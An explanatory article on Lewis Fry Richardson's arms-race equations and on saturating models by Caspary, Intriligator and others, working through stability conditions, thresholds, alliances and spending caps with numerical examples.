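# Saturation in arms-race models and whether military buildups level off

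## What is an arms-race model, and what counts as levelling off?

An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which two hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. An arms-race model uses equations to calculate how fast each side's arms will grow or shrink, given what each side holds today. From these rates, one can work out whether the build-up levels off or keeps going.

The best-known arms-race model is linear. Each side's response rises in proportion to the rival's arms, however large these become, so the model allows unlimited growth. Saturating models put a maximum on some part of the process, such as the response or the yearly budget. Choosing between the two kinds of model means making an assumption about how states behave, and anyone who predicts a plateau or a runaway race has to defend that assumption.

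### Richardson and his two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker who worked on weather forecasting before he studied war, developed the linear model. During the First World War he resigned from the Meteorological Office to join an ambulance unit in France, where he began to work on a scientific account of why wars happen (Watson 2026, *Lewis Fry Richardson*). He rejoined the Office after the war but resigned again in 1920, when the Air Ministry took it over. In 1940 he retired early to study war full time, turning down a chair in meteorology to do so. His book on arms races, *Arms and Insecurity*, did not find a publisher until 1960, seven years after his death. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, attributes the delay to how unorthodox formal models of conflict were at the time.

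Richardson wanted to explain how nations drift into war without anyone quite choosing it. According to Rapoport's encyclopedia article *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, he left out ultimatums, alliances and territorial claims, and looked for pressures that act on whole populations much as physical forces act on the air. He wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Richardson (1951) acknowledged in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* that this treatment was a caricature. Later theorists have criticized the model on the same grounds. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that its states react automatically and make no decisions about building or using weapons.

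The two equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the amount of armament one side holds, and y is the amount the other holds. dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, for instance in missiles per year. The three pressures on the right-hand side add up to that rate.

The term ky is the response to the rival. The fear coefficient k (Richardson called it the "defence coefficient") measures how much this side arms per year in response to each unit of the rival's arms. If k is 0.2 per year, a rival with 100 missiles pushes this side to add 20 a year. The coefficient l measures the same response for the other side.

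The term −ax slows the build-up because arms cost money, need upkeep and wear out. The more arms a state already has, the stronger this effect. The coefficients a and b measure this fatigue. If a is 0.3 and the state holds 100 missiles, fatigue reduces the build-up by 30 missiles a year.

The grievance terms g and h are constants that do not depend on anyone's arms. Richardson meant them to represent feelings about the treaty situation, so they are positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one. With g at 20, the state in the example adds 20 − 30 + 20 = 10 missiles in the year.

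Grievance matters most when arms are low. If both sides scrap all their arms, x and y are zero and the fear and fatigue terms vanish, but both sides start arming again at once if g and h are positive. Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament without satisfaction does not last. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* also quote his view that much of what people blame as aggressive intention, g or h, is really defensiveness, k or l. An observer who sees only a rival's growing arsenal cannot easily tell the two apart.

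The fatigue term is open to more than one reading as well. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that a and b could stand for economic exhaustion, as Richardson meant, or for bureaucratic inertia, or for the speed at which a state moves towards the arsenal it wants. A little algebra shows how the last reading works. The first equation is the same as

dx/dt = a × [(k/a)y + g/a − x]

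and the part before the minus sign is a desired stock. The state compares it with what it has and closes a fraction a of the gap each year. In the example the desired stock is about 133 missiles, the gap is 33, and three-tenths of the gap is again 10. Smith's historical case of such a rule is British policy before 1914, which called for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. In these terms y is the size of those two navies together, k/a is 1 and g is zero. The arithmetic is identical under every reading, but the explanation changes, and with it one's idea of what might make a or k rise or fall.

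### Stock, flow, equilibrium and threshold

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the balance owed on a credit card. A flow is an amount per period, such as the purchases, interest and repayments that raise or lower that balance each month. Weapons in service are a stock, while weapons built, weapons retired and military spending are flows.

Suppose the cardholder buys $30 of goods a month, pays 2% monthly interest and repays 5% of the balance each month. At a balance of $1,000, purchases and interest add $50 and the repayment removes $50, so the balance is in equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable because a balance above or below $1,000 moves back towards it. At $1,200, the $60 repayment exceeds the $54 added, so the balance falls, and at $800 it rises.

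Now suppose the cardholder stops buying and repays a flat $20 a month instead. At $1,000 the interest is also $20, so this too is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. At $900 the interest is only $18, so the debt shrinks, slowly and then faster, until it is gone. At $1,100 the interest is $22, so the debt grows by more each month, without limit. An unstable equilibrium like this is a threshold, because the outcome depends on which side of it the debt starts.

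The resemblance to Richardson's model is exact when the two rivals are alike. Then x equals y, k equals l and so on, and his pair of equations reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. Interest corresponds to fear, since each side's arms prompt the rival to arm, which prompts the first side to arm further. The percentage repayment corresponds to fatigue, the purchases to grievance, and the flat repayment to negative grievance, or goodwill. With the missile numbers used above, both sides settle at 200, where fear adds 40 a year, grievance adds 20 and fatigue removes 60. Other numbers give a threshold instead, depending on the fear and fatigue coefficients. When the rivals differ, the boundary is a line through the unstable equilibrium, because a large arsenal on one side can make up for a small one on the other. Richardson believed that Europe had been almost exactly at such a boundary. He put it at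 about £195 million of combined yearly defence spending by France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and in 1909 they spent £199 million.

The last example measures a flow, pounds per year, whereas the missile example measured a stock. Richardson moved between the two. Bellany (1975), in *The Richardson theory of 'arms races'*, found it hard to decide precisely what the theory refers to, and observed that Richardson seems to have framed it at first for stocks of arms. In the 1951 article, x and y are "war-like preparations". When Richardson turned to data, he used defence budgets and subtracted exports to the other side, so x, unlike a stock of missiles, could fall below zero and stand for cooperation. Smith says x might be spending, warships, warheads, the accuracy of missiles, or even hostility. He counts this vagueness as both a strength and a weakness, because it lets the model fit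 many rivalries but also makes it hard to say what evidence would refute it.

What levelling off means depends on whether x is a stock of weapons or spending. At equilibrium, the arsenal stops growing if x is a stock, but if x is spending, only the budget stops growing, and a constant budget can go on buying additional weapons every year. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* treats x as spending and interprets a stable equilibrium as a balance of power with constant expenditure on each side. Treating x and y as stocks, and calling spending a flow, avoids the confusion. Fearon makes a similar distinction among more recent models. In some, weapons accumulate from year to year, while others in effect describe how many soldiers a state hires each year, with nothing carried over.

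### Four things "levelling off" can mean

People who say a build-up has levelled off may be looking at different quantities. The table shows an imaginary state that starts with 1,000 missiles. "Added" excludes replacements for missiles that wear out, and missile prices stay the same.

| Meaning | What holds steady | Missiles after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant stock | The number of missiles | 1,000 |
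| Constant yearly addition | 50 missiles added each year | 2,000 |
| Constant share of national income | The percentage of income that pays for additions; these start at 50 a year and income grows 3% a year | about 2,340 |
| Rising ceiling | The stock stays at the limit, and the limit doubles every five years | 16,000 |

In the two equations, only a constant stock is an equilibrium, with dx/dt at zero. A state may still have to build weapons to keep its stock constant. If 5% of its missiles wear out each year, it has to build 50 a year to stay at 1,000, and someone looking at the procurement budget would see a busy programme.

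With a constant yearly addition, the arsenal grows in a straight line. Bellany likens this to simple interest, and a runaway race to compound interest. Growth slows in percentage terms, since 50 missiles are 5% of an initial stock of 1,000 but only about 2.5% of the stock twenty years later, yet the arsenal still grows by the same number each year. If a state buys 50 missiles a year and loses 5% of its stock to wear each year, the stock settles at 1,000, but if it loses none, the stock never levels off. Flat yearly purchases, or a model that caps only the yearly build-up, are therefore compatible with either a flat stock or an endlessly growing one, depending on how long the weapons last.

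A constant share of national income is an even weaker sense of levelling off, because the share stays flat when spending and income grow together. In the example, the money for new missiles is about 80% higher after twenty years, although its share of income hasn't changed. The share is a fair measure of how heavily arms weigh on an economy, but a poor measure of how many arms there are or what a rival has to fear.

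Saturation is easiest to misread when the ceiling is rising. At any given date a real limit holds the state back, perhaps the size of its economy or the number of missiles its factories can produce, and a model of that one year would properly include a saturation term. But if growth or new technology keeps raising the limit, a stock at the limit rises too, and can rise as steeply as any in the linear model. If the limit rises in jumps, the stock goes through a series of plateaus, and an observer may mistake one of them for the end of the race. Forecasting a lasting plateau therefore requires showing that a limit exists and explaining what would keep it where it is.

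### A stable race is not the same as a low risk of war

"Stable" has two meanings in this field. In Richardson's model, an arms race is stable if the stocks return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Strategic stability loosely means a low risk of war between nuclear powers. Smith warns against confusing the two.

Specialists do not fully agree on what strategic stability is. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports usages that range from peaceful relations in general to a narrow one in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Kurita uses the same two conditions in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*. Acton would tie both more closely to fear, and calls a relationship stable when neither side has reason to change its forces out of concern that the other might strike first in a crisis.

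Confusingly, "arms race stability" can have either meaning, and a race can be stable in Richardson's sense but not in the strategists'. In the example that settles at 200 missiles a side, fear still pushes each state to add 40 a year at that level, so the incentive to build remains even though fatigue offsets it.

The size of the stocks can be a poor guide to crisis stability. Two states may keep their arsenals constant for decades, but if each could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, both have a reason to fire early. Adding missiles on submarines increases the stock but may make a first strike less tempting, because enough of them would survive to retaliate. Acton notes that every state with nuclear weapons has road-mobile missiles or missile submarines, and presumes that the wish to survive an attack motivated most of these programmes.

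Richardson thought that runaway growth could end in war. Smith replies that in principle it could end in bankruptcy. The equations cannot settle this because they do not include a decision to use force. They also miss changes that do not affect the totals. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles of two existing types to Cuba, partly because he feared that the United States might exploit its strategic advantage. The move would hardly have changed a count of Soviet missiles, but it set off the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

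## When does the linear model predict growth without limit?

In Richardson's model, a build-up can grow without limit only if the product of the two fear coefficients, kl, is at least as large as the product of the two fatigue coefficients, ab. This condition is enough to produce a runaway race when grievances are positive, but when they are negative, the outcome also depends on how many weapons the two sides start with.

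### Finding the equilibrium

At an equilibrium neither stock changes, so both rates are zero:

0 = ky − ax + g

0 = lx − by + h

The second equation gives y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting this into the first and collecting the terms in x gives

x* = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

where the asterisk marks the equilibrium value. The same steps for the other side give y* = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The two formulas share a denominator. If ab exceeds kl, the denominator is positive, and positive grievances lead to positive arms levels. If kl exceeds ab, positive grievances lead to negative levels, which no real arsenal can have, so there is no equilibrium for the two sides to reach.

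The same comparison determines whether an equilibrium is stable. Suppose the first side permanently acquires one extra missile. The second side adds missiles until its own fatigue stops the buildup, leaving it with l/b more than before. The first side then adds k/a missiles for each of those, or kl/ab in total. If kl/ab is below one, meaning that restraint outweighs mutual fear, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the total increase is finite. If it is above one, each round is larger than the last.

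The formal proof, which *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets out, looks at how far each stock is from its equilibrium value. These distances grow or shrink like e^λt, where λ has two possible values:

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

With the minus sign, λ is always negative. With the plus sign, it is negative when ab exceeds kl and positive when kl exceeds ab. The grievances g and h do not appear in the formula, so they cannot affect stability. Both values of λ are real, so the stocks never cycle around the equilibrium. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows that a long enough reaction delay can make a stable equilibrium unstable.

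Because the condition multiplies the two sides' coefficients, a calm state can offset a nervous one. If both fatigue coefficients are 0.3, ab is 0.09. With fear coefficients of 0.5 for the nervous side and 0.1 for the calm side, kl is 0.05 and the race is stable. If both grievances are 1, the nervous side settles at 20 and the calm side at 10. But if the calm side's fear coefficient rises to 0.18, kl reaches 0.09 and the equilibrium disappears, even though that side's fear coefficient is still below its fatigue coefficient.

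The condition is easier to see on a phase plane, a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, where each point stands for a pair of arsenals. The points where x holds steady form a straight line with slope a/k. To the right of this line, the first side has more arms than its fear and grievance can sustain, so x falls; to the left, x rises. The points where y holds steady form a second line, with slope l/b, and y falls above it and rises below it. The equilibrium is the point where the lines cross.

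If the missiles in the previous section's example are counted in batches of 20, g and h are 1, a and b are 0.3, and k and l are 0.2. The first line then has a slope of 1.5 and meets the vertical axis at −5, while the second has a slope of two-thirds and meets it at 3.3. Because the first line is steeper and meets the axis lower down, the two lines cross, at (10, 10), and the arsenals move towards that point wherever they start.

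As fear increases, the first line becomes flatter and the second steeper. When ab equals kl, the lines are parallel, as Smith notes, and with positive grievances they never meet. If fear increases further, the lines spread apart wherever arms are positive. Between the lines, both stocks keep rising and never leave the widening gap. Changing the grievances shifts the lines without tilting them, so it moves the crossing but cannot change whether it is stable.

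### A small change in fear

For two identical rivals, the equilibrium formula simplifies to x* = g/(a − k). With a at 0.3 and g at 1, each side's stock settles at 10 when k is 0.2 and at 50 when k is 0.28. The table shows how each side's stock grows from zero for four values of the fear coefficient, k.

| k | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
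| 0.20 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10.0 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.28 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 31.6 | 43.2 | Settles at 50 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | Grows by 1 a year for ever |
| 0.32 | 11.1 | 24.6 | 85.9 | 319.5 | Grows without limit |

Near the boundary, a tiny change in the fear coefficient k greatly changes the equilibrium. Raising k from 0.20 to 0.21 lifts the equilibrium from 10 to about 11, but raising it from 0.28 to 0.29 lifts the equilibrium from 50 to 100, and at 0.30 there is no equilibrium. Forecasting a plateau near the boundary therefore requires knowing k to within a few per cent. The plateau might also be so high that the state could never afford it, in which case something outside the model would stop the build-up first.

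Stocks also approach equilibrium more slowly as k nears a. The gap closes at a rate of a − k, so it halves in about seven years when k is 0.2, but takes about 35 years when k is 0.28. The last three races in the table have similar stocks after a decade (9.1, 10.0 and 11.1), although one will level off and another will grow exponentially. A few years of data may not distinguish them.

Percentage growth can also be misleading, because it can fall throughout a race that never ends. In the runaway race with k at 0.32, the yearly growth rate is k − a plus g divided by the stock. The rate is 12% at a stock of 10 and 3% at a stock of 100, and it falls towards k − a, which is 2%. It falls because grievance adds a constant amount each year, which is a smaller share of a larger stock, until almost all of the growth comes from fear.

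Parity between the rivals also does not show that a race is over. If one of the identical rivals starts with more weapons, the difference shrinks at a rate of a + k, so when k is 0.32, a lead halves in little more than a year. Martins (2021) proves in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model* that the budgets of any number of identical states converge, even when the average budget grows without limit.

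Greater grievance raises the level at which stocks settle, and the rise is larger when fear, k, is stronger. If g and h both rise from 1 to 2, the equilibrium doubles, from 10 to 20 when k is 0.2 and from 50 to 100 when k is 0.28. If only one side's grievance rises by 1, that side's stock goes up by 6 and its rival's by 4 when k is 0.2. When k is 0.28, close to the boundary, the increases are about 26 and 24, so the rival's stock grows almost as much as that of the side with the added grievance.

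Unlimited growth is impossible in practice. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, suggest two ways to interpret the model's prediction of it. Beyond a certain level of escalation, the conflict may change in nature, for example because war breaks out, so that the equations no longer apply. Or a constraint that the equations leave out may hold the two sides at some maximum. On either interpretation, the linear model can show that a build-up will not stop by itself, but not where it will stop.

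### Why satisfied rivals can still race

So far both grievances have been positive. Now suppose both sides are content, with g and h at −1, but easily frightened, with k at 0.4 and a still at 0.3. The formula again gives an equilibrium of 10 (−1 divided by −0.1), but this time it is unstable. It is a threshold like the one in the credit card example with flat repayments.

If each side starts with 9, goodwill and fatigue slightly outweigh fear, and the stocks begin to fall. As they fall, each side has less to fear, so the stocks fall faster, and after about 23 years both sides have disarmed completely. If each side starts with 11 instead, it has 20 after 23 years and about 158 after 50. When the starting stocks are unequal, the outcome in this example depends on whether they add up to more or less than 20, so stocks of 15 and 4 lead to disarmament, while 15 and 6 lead to a race.

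Goodwill guarantees disarmament only if the equilibrium is stable. With k at 0.2 and both grievances at −1, the two sides disarm from any starting point.

A one-off arms reduction has very different effects in the two cases. If the rivals in the stable example, with positive grievances, cut their stocks from 10 to 5, they build back up towards 10. If the satisfied but frightened rivals cut theirs from 11 to 9, their runaway race turns into disarmament, even though neither side's feelings have changed. Conversely, a temporary build-up, perhaps against some third country, could push these rivals over the threshold and start a race that continues after the original reason has gone.

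Once the race is under way, each government could honestly say that it has no aggressive aims and would disarm if the other did. It adds weapons only in response to the weapons it faces, but its rival may mistake the additions for a sign of aggression. If each side assumes the worst, k rises and the threshold falls. With k at 0.5, the threshold is 5 rather than 10, so rivals that start with 9 each now race. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connects this case to what Richardson called a "tragic moral dilemma".

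The argument relies on the states continuing to react in the same way. A government that understood the mechanism might try to reassure its rival or restrain its own response, which would lower k or l.

### Does economic restraint really make a race stable?

In Richardson's interpretation, a and b represent the burden of armaments, so a heavier burden makes a race more stable. The political scientist William Caspary challenged this in 1967. As explained in the previous section, the first equation can also describe a state that moves towards a desired stock, with k/a as the number of weapons it wants for each weapon its rival has. If planners choose that ratio on military grounds, k and a are no longer independent.

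Call the desired ratios r and s, so that k = ra and l = sb. The stability condition ab > kl then becomes ab > rs × ab, and dividing both sides by ab leaves

rs < 1

The fatigue coefficients have dropped out, so the outcome depends on whether the two sides' military goals are compatible. If each wants 90% of what the other has, rs is 0.81 and the stocks settle. If each wants 110%, rs is 1.21 and no pair of sufficiently large arsenals can satisfy both. Economic conditions may affect how fast the states pursue their goals, but not whether the race ends.

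A race with *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.33 grows at a rate that tends to 3% a year. In Richardson's interpretation, *a* is fatigue, and a rise to 0.35 would stop the race because *a* would then exceed *k*. In Caspary's interpretation, *a* only sets how fast the state moves towards its desired stock. If *a* rises to 0.35, *k* rises with it to 0.385, and the race speeds up to 3.5% a year instead of stopping.

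Caspary's objection is strongest where states plan in ratios, as Britain did with its navy before 1914. It is weaker if a finance ministry can make planners accept a lower ratio, because economic strain then enters the condition again through r. But then the model should include the budget explicitly, and Caspary went on to propose a saturating model that does.

The result also depends on whether states react to the rival's total, to the gap between the two arsenals, or to the speed of the rival's build-up. Richardson considered reactions to the gap, which he called rivalry. The first equation then becomes dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g, where K measures the response to each weapon by which the rival is ahead. This has the original form, with K in place of k and a + K in place of a. If L is the other state's equivalent of K, (a + K)(b + L) is always greater than KL, so this race is stable however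 strong the rivalry. In terms of ratios, each state always wants slightly less than parity.

Richardson rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur, but that reason is not enough by itself. Suppose two identical rivals react only to the gap between them, with a at 0.02 and g at 1. Starting from zero, they follow the same path as the race with k at 0.28 in the table, still building after a century and eventually settling at 50. Most observers would call that an arms race. Better evidence against the gap version would be a build-up whose yearly additions keep increasing, because the additions always shrink when identical rivals start with equal arms. Richardson believed that European defence spending had accelerated in this way before 1914.

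Beckmann and colleagues study the third possibility, in which each side responds to the change in the other's arms. Left alone, each stock returns to a base level, and every unit the rival adds per year provokes a certain number of units in return. Both sides end up at their base levels if the product of the two responses is below one. This holds when each side answers an increase with a smaller one, but a side that responds weakly can also compensate for one that responds strongly. The speeds at which the stocks return to their base levels do not affect the outcome. Beckmann and colleagues find this condition more plausible than Richardson's original one. But the model implies that a rival's large but constant arsenal provokes no response, which is hard to believe of a state that is far behind.

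### More than two states

Suppose three or more identical states, n in total, each react to every other with the same fear coefficient k. Martins shows that their stocks grow without limit if (n − 1)k exceeds a, and that the growth rate tends to (n − 1)k − a.

With a at 0.3 and k at 0.2, any two of the states would settle at 10 if the third did not exist. With all three, each state faces two rivals, so its total fear is 0.4, which exceeds its fatigue of 0.3. The stocks therefore grow without limit, at a rate that approaches 10% a year. An analyst who studied each rivalry separately would wrongly conclude that none was dangerous.

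When states fear each other less, it takes more of them to produce a race without limit. With k at 0.1, two states settle at 5 each and three at 10 each. Four are exactly on the boundary, and five or more race without limit. Martins concludes that no international system can stay stable as the number of states grows indefinitely, and takes this as partial support for the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that a system with two great powers is the most stable.

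The conclusion assumes that each new state increases every other state's total fear by an amount that does not shrink toward zero as more states join. Martins makes this assumption explicit for states that differ from one another. But many states hardly react to most others, and a government with five rivals may divide its attention among them rather than worry five times as much. If k fell in inverse proportion to the number of rivals, adding states would not affect stability. Stability depends on the number and strength of hostile relationships, so adding a distant country that nobody fears has no effect.

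Alliances remove some of these relationships. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, used mathematics from the study of market prices to prove that forming an alliance cannot destabilize a linear arms race that is already stable. An alliance also cannot raise any country's equilibrium stock, and will usually lower it. The proof assumes that no fear coefficient or grievance is negative. Like Richardson, Šiljak treats an alliance as a reduction in the allies' fear of each other, possibly to zero, while all the other coefficients stay the same.

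The result depends on a stability condition that applies to any number of states. It requires that each country can be given a positive weight so that its weighted fatigue exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions its arms provoke in the others. For two countries this reduces to ab > kl, and for identical countries to a > (n − 1)k. An alliance reduces some of the reactions and increases none, so if the condition held before, it still holds. The equilibrium stocks also fall, because each weapon now provokes fewer weapons elsewhere.

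In the stable three-state example, where k is 0.1 and each state settles at 10, suppose two states form an alliance and stop fearing each other. The allies then settle at about 5.7 each and the outsider at about 7.1. The outsider also benefits, even though its fear and grievance have not changed, because the allies it faces are less heavily armed.

An alliance may stabilize a race that would otherwise grow without limit. With k at 0.2, the three states had no equilibrium, but if two of them become allies, they settle at 50 each and the outsider at 70. This fits Martins's result. The third state made the race unstable by adding hostile relationships, and the alliance restores stability by removing one. The stocks are still several times the 10 at which any two of the states would have settled alone.

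An alliance may frighten the countries it leaves out. Šiljak acknowledges that the theorem does not cover outsiders who react more strongly to the allied countries, but adds that the stability condition can still show how much stronger their reaction can become before the race is unstable. In the example with k at 0.1, suppose the outsider's fear of each ally doubles to 0.2. The allies settle at 8 each, still less than before, but the outsider settles at 14, more than before. If its fear of each ally rises above 0.45, the model predicts growth without limit. Whether an alliance calms an arms race therefore depends on whether it reassures its members more than it alarms everyone else.

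Beckmann and colleagues point out that a state may cut its own forces when its ally arms, because it can rely on the ally's protection. The fear coefficient between them is then negative, which Šiljak's assumptions exclude. If two allies are identical and this free-riding coefficient is larger in magnitude than the fatigue coefficient, any difference between their forces grows until one has disarmed and the other does all the arming.

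Negative coefficients can also make arms stocks rise and fall in an endless cycle instead of levelling off or growing without limit. Beckmann and colleagues consider a third party, such as a peacekeeping force, that becomes more involved as two rivals arm and whose involvement makes both of them disarm. Without the third party, the rivals would race without limit, because their fear coefficients are 0.1 and their fatigue coefficients only 0.05. With it, their stocks cycle. The cycle keeps a constant size only because the fear coefficient in this example is exactly twice the fatigue coefficient. The swings would gradually die out if fear were slightly weaker and grow if it were slightly stronger.

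## What kind of saturation makes a build-up stop?

A build-up stops if there is a limit on how strongly a state reacts to its rival, or on how much it can spend, as long as weapons also wear out or cost money to keep. A limit on the hostility between the two countries does not stop a race driven by fear. If weapons never wear out and cost nothing to keep, the stock keeps growing even when factories can build only a fixed number a year.

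The table shows each side's stock of arms when a cap applies to one part of the model at a time. The two rivals are identical, each starting with no arms and having a fear coefficient of 0.4, a fatigue coefficient of 0.3 and a grievance of 1.

| What has a cap | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2 | 111.8 | 1,474 | Grows without limit |
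| Hostility, at 1 a year | 17.2 | 111.8 | 1,474 | Grows without limit |
| Reaction to the rival, at 5 a year | 15.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Settles at 20 |
| Arms budget including upkeep, at 6 a year | 15.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Settles at 20 |
| Construction, at 6 a year, with no wear or upkeep | 45.6 | 135.6 | 285.6 | Grows by 6 a year for ever |

### A limit on the reaction to the rival

Replace Richardson's fear term ky with a reaction F(y) that can take any shape but never exceeds a maximum, R. Then

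dx/dt = F(y) − ax + g ≤ R + g − ax

and the right-hand side is negative whenever x is greater than (R + g)/a. A stock above that level must fall, whatever the rival does. With R at 5, g at 1 and a at 0.3, the level is 20. If a war left one side with 100, the excess of 80 would at least halve every 2.3 years.

This ceiling does not depend on the fear coefficient k. If k is 4 instead of 0.4, the two rivals in the table still settle at 20, but sooner. Fear can matter in other ways, because some saturating models have more than one equilibrium.

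A build-up stops even if only one of the two states has a limited reaction. Suppose the second state reacts in Richardson's linear way, with no maximum. The first state's stock still cannot stay above 20, so the second's cannot stay above (20l + h)/b, which is 30 with the numbers in the table. Even with a fear coefficient of 4, that limit would be 270.

A ceiling alone still allows arms stocks to cycle endlessly below it. But the stocks settle if each side responds without delay to a rise in the other's arms by building more. Once both stocks are rising, each increase pushes the other up further, so neither can start to fall, and the ceiling makes both level off.

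The argument's weakness is that it applies to any R, including one too large to matter. If R were 500, the ceiling would be 1,670, and the limit would have no effect on the two rivals for the first 48 years. Reactions almost certainly saturate eventually, but a forecast needs a value for R and a reason for the limit. The most plausible reason is strategic: a state may decide that it has enough weapons for its purposes.

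### A limit on the budget

A budget limit concerns a state's money rather than its motives. *Some simple models of arms races* (Intriligator, 1964) already allowed for the constraints that Richardson's model neglects. The simplest is a ceiling, C, on what a state can spend on arms in a year. If each weapon costs 1 to build and M a year to keep, a state with x weapons has at most C − Mx left for new ones. At x = C/M, upkeep takes the entire budget and the build-up has to stop. If C is 6 and M is 0.3, that happens at 20 weapons.

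The budget limit and the reaction limit give the same path in the table because 5 for the reaction plus 1 for grievance makes 6. The paths differ when grievance changes. If g rises from 1 to 4, the state with a limited reaction can go up to 30, because the limit doesn't apply to grievance. The state with a limited budget still stops at 20 because it cannot pay for more weapons, though it may want many more.

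Wear limits an arsenal in the same way as upkeep. In a sample arms-race model for Vensim, a program for simulating stocks and flows, a state can spend at most a fixed share of its economic capacity on arms, which last 20 years on average. If the economy is constant, the arsenal can never be worth more than 20 years of maximum spending. The user can set the lifetime anywhere from 2 to 60 years, which changes this ceiling by a factor of 30 without changing the budget.

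The budget argument fails if the spending ceiling, C, rises with the rival's arsenal. Governments decide how much of the national income to spend on arms, and a frightened government can decide to spend more. Suppose C is 6 plus 0.35 for every weapon the rival has. Each extra weapon on one side raises the other side's C by 0.35, but matching that weapon adds only 0.3 to its upkeep, so the budget doesn't limit the arsenals of two identical rivals. Anyone who relies on C has to show that it is the most the state could spend, not just the most it has been willing to spend so far.

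Some modellers skip this question and cap the stock directly. Patel (2025) adds a "carrying capacity" to Richardson's model, meaning the highest level of military strength that a country can sustain, and applies the models to Russian and Ukrainian defence spending from 1994 to 2021. The term comes from ecology, where it refers to the largest population an environment can support. A constant carrying capacity guarantees a plateau by assumption, so the modeller still has to explain where the number comes from and why it should stay the same.

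### Caspary's model

The most thorough early attempt to put the budget into the equations is William Caspary's *Richardson's Model of Arms Races*, published in 1967 in *International Studies Quarterly*. Caspary had objected that Richardson's fatigue coefficient might only determine how fast a state reaches the arsenal it wants. The alternative model gives economic limits a place of their own, with a resource ceiling C, a yearly upkeep M for each unit of arms, and a curve that connects what a state wants to spend with what it does spend:

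f(z) = C(1 − e^(−z/C))

Here z is desired spending and f(z) is actual spending. The two are almost equal when z is small compared with the ceiling, C. A state that wants to spend a tenth of its ceiling spends 95% of what it wants. One that wants to spend the whole ceiling spends 63% of the ceiling, and one that wants to spend three times the ceiling spends 95% of the ceiling.

The slope of the curve is e^(−z/C), which equals 1 − f/C, the share of the ceiling that is still unspent. If the state is already spending 80% of C, only 20 cents of each extra dollar it wants to spend out of fear reach the armed forces. Other claims on the money become harder to override as spending nears the ceiling, so the build-up slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly.

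The parts fit together most simply if fear and grievance determine the desired spending and upkeep comes out of the actual spending:

dx/dt = C(1 − e^(−(ky + g)/C)) − Mx

At low levels of arms, f(z) is nearly z, and the equation becomes dx/dt = ky + g − Mx. This is Richardson's equation with upkeep in place of fatigue. The two models therefore agree at the beginning of a race, when neither state is straining its resources, and diverge later.

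The equation above gives Caspary's final version an equilibrium between a minimum stock of arms and C/M. The minimum is the stock that grievance alone would lead a state to keep if its rival had no arms, so a state with an armed rival keeps more. At C/M, upkeep would take the whole spending ceiling C, but actual spending is always a little below C, so the stock must fall. For identical rivals with positive grievances there is exactly one equilibrium, because the spending curve bends downwards and can cross the straight line of upkeep costs only once.

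With the numbers in the table (k = 0.4, M = 0.3, g = 1 and C = 6), the minimum is 3.1 and the ceiling is 20. Starting from zero, each side in the saturating race has 8.4 after 10 years and 12.3 after 25, and settles at 12.8. The linear race reaches 111.8 after 25 years and is still accelerating. Caspary also compared the two models over 25 years, and there too the linear race keeps climbing while the saturating one flattens out.

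The height of the plateau depends heavily on C. If C is 12 instead of 6, the rivals settle at 22.8. An analyst who misjudges what a state can afford by a factor of two will therefore misjudge where its build-up ends by almost as much, even if the rest of the model is correct.

Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, reports that reviewers agreed Caspary's treatment of economic burdens was the most elaborate. Later statistical work still used cruder cost terms, largely because the model's curve makes the coefficients hard to estimate. More recently, Wilmes (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, takes Caspary's conditions as a starting point for a simulation.

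### When only hostility has a limit

Several recent models put the limit on hostility instead. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, keep the fear terms, ky and lx, linear but replace Richardson's constant grievances, g and h, with bounded functions that can vary with time and both sides' arms. They attribute hostility to the media's influence on public opinion, and suggest that civil society or international organizations should control how far it can go.

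These terms are the problem. One of the examples in the paper has fatigue coefficients of one half and fear coefficients of 1, so that kl is four times ab. Adding the two equations together gives

d(x + y)/dt = ½(x + y) + g + h

If hostility never falls below zero, the combined stock doubles at least once every 1.4 years, however tight the upper limit on hostility is. If g and h can instead vary between −1 and 1, goodwill can subtract at most 2 weapons a year. Once the two sides have more than 4 weapons between them, the race therefore continues even if both populations feel as friendly as the model allows. Martynyuk and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way, by showing that the product of the two stocks keeps growing under suitable assumptions about hostility.

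A limit on hostility is still useful when the linear part of the model is stable, because arms stocks then settle at a level that depends on grievance. Campaigns against propaganda would lower that level, but they cannot make a buildup level off where fear is too strong.

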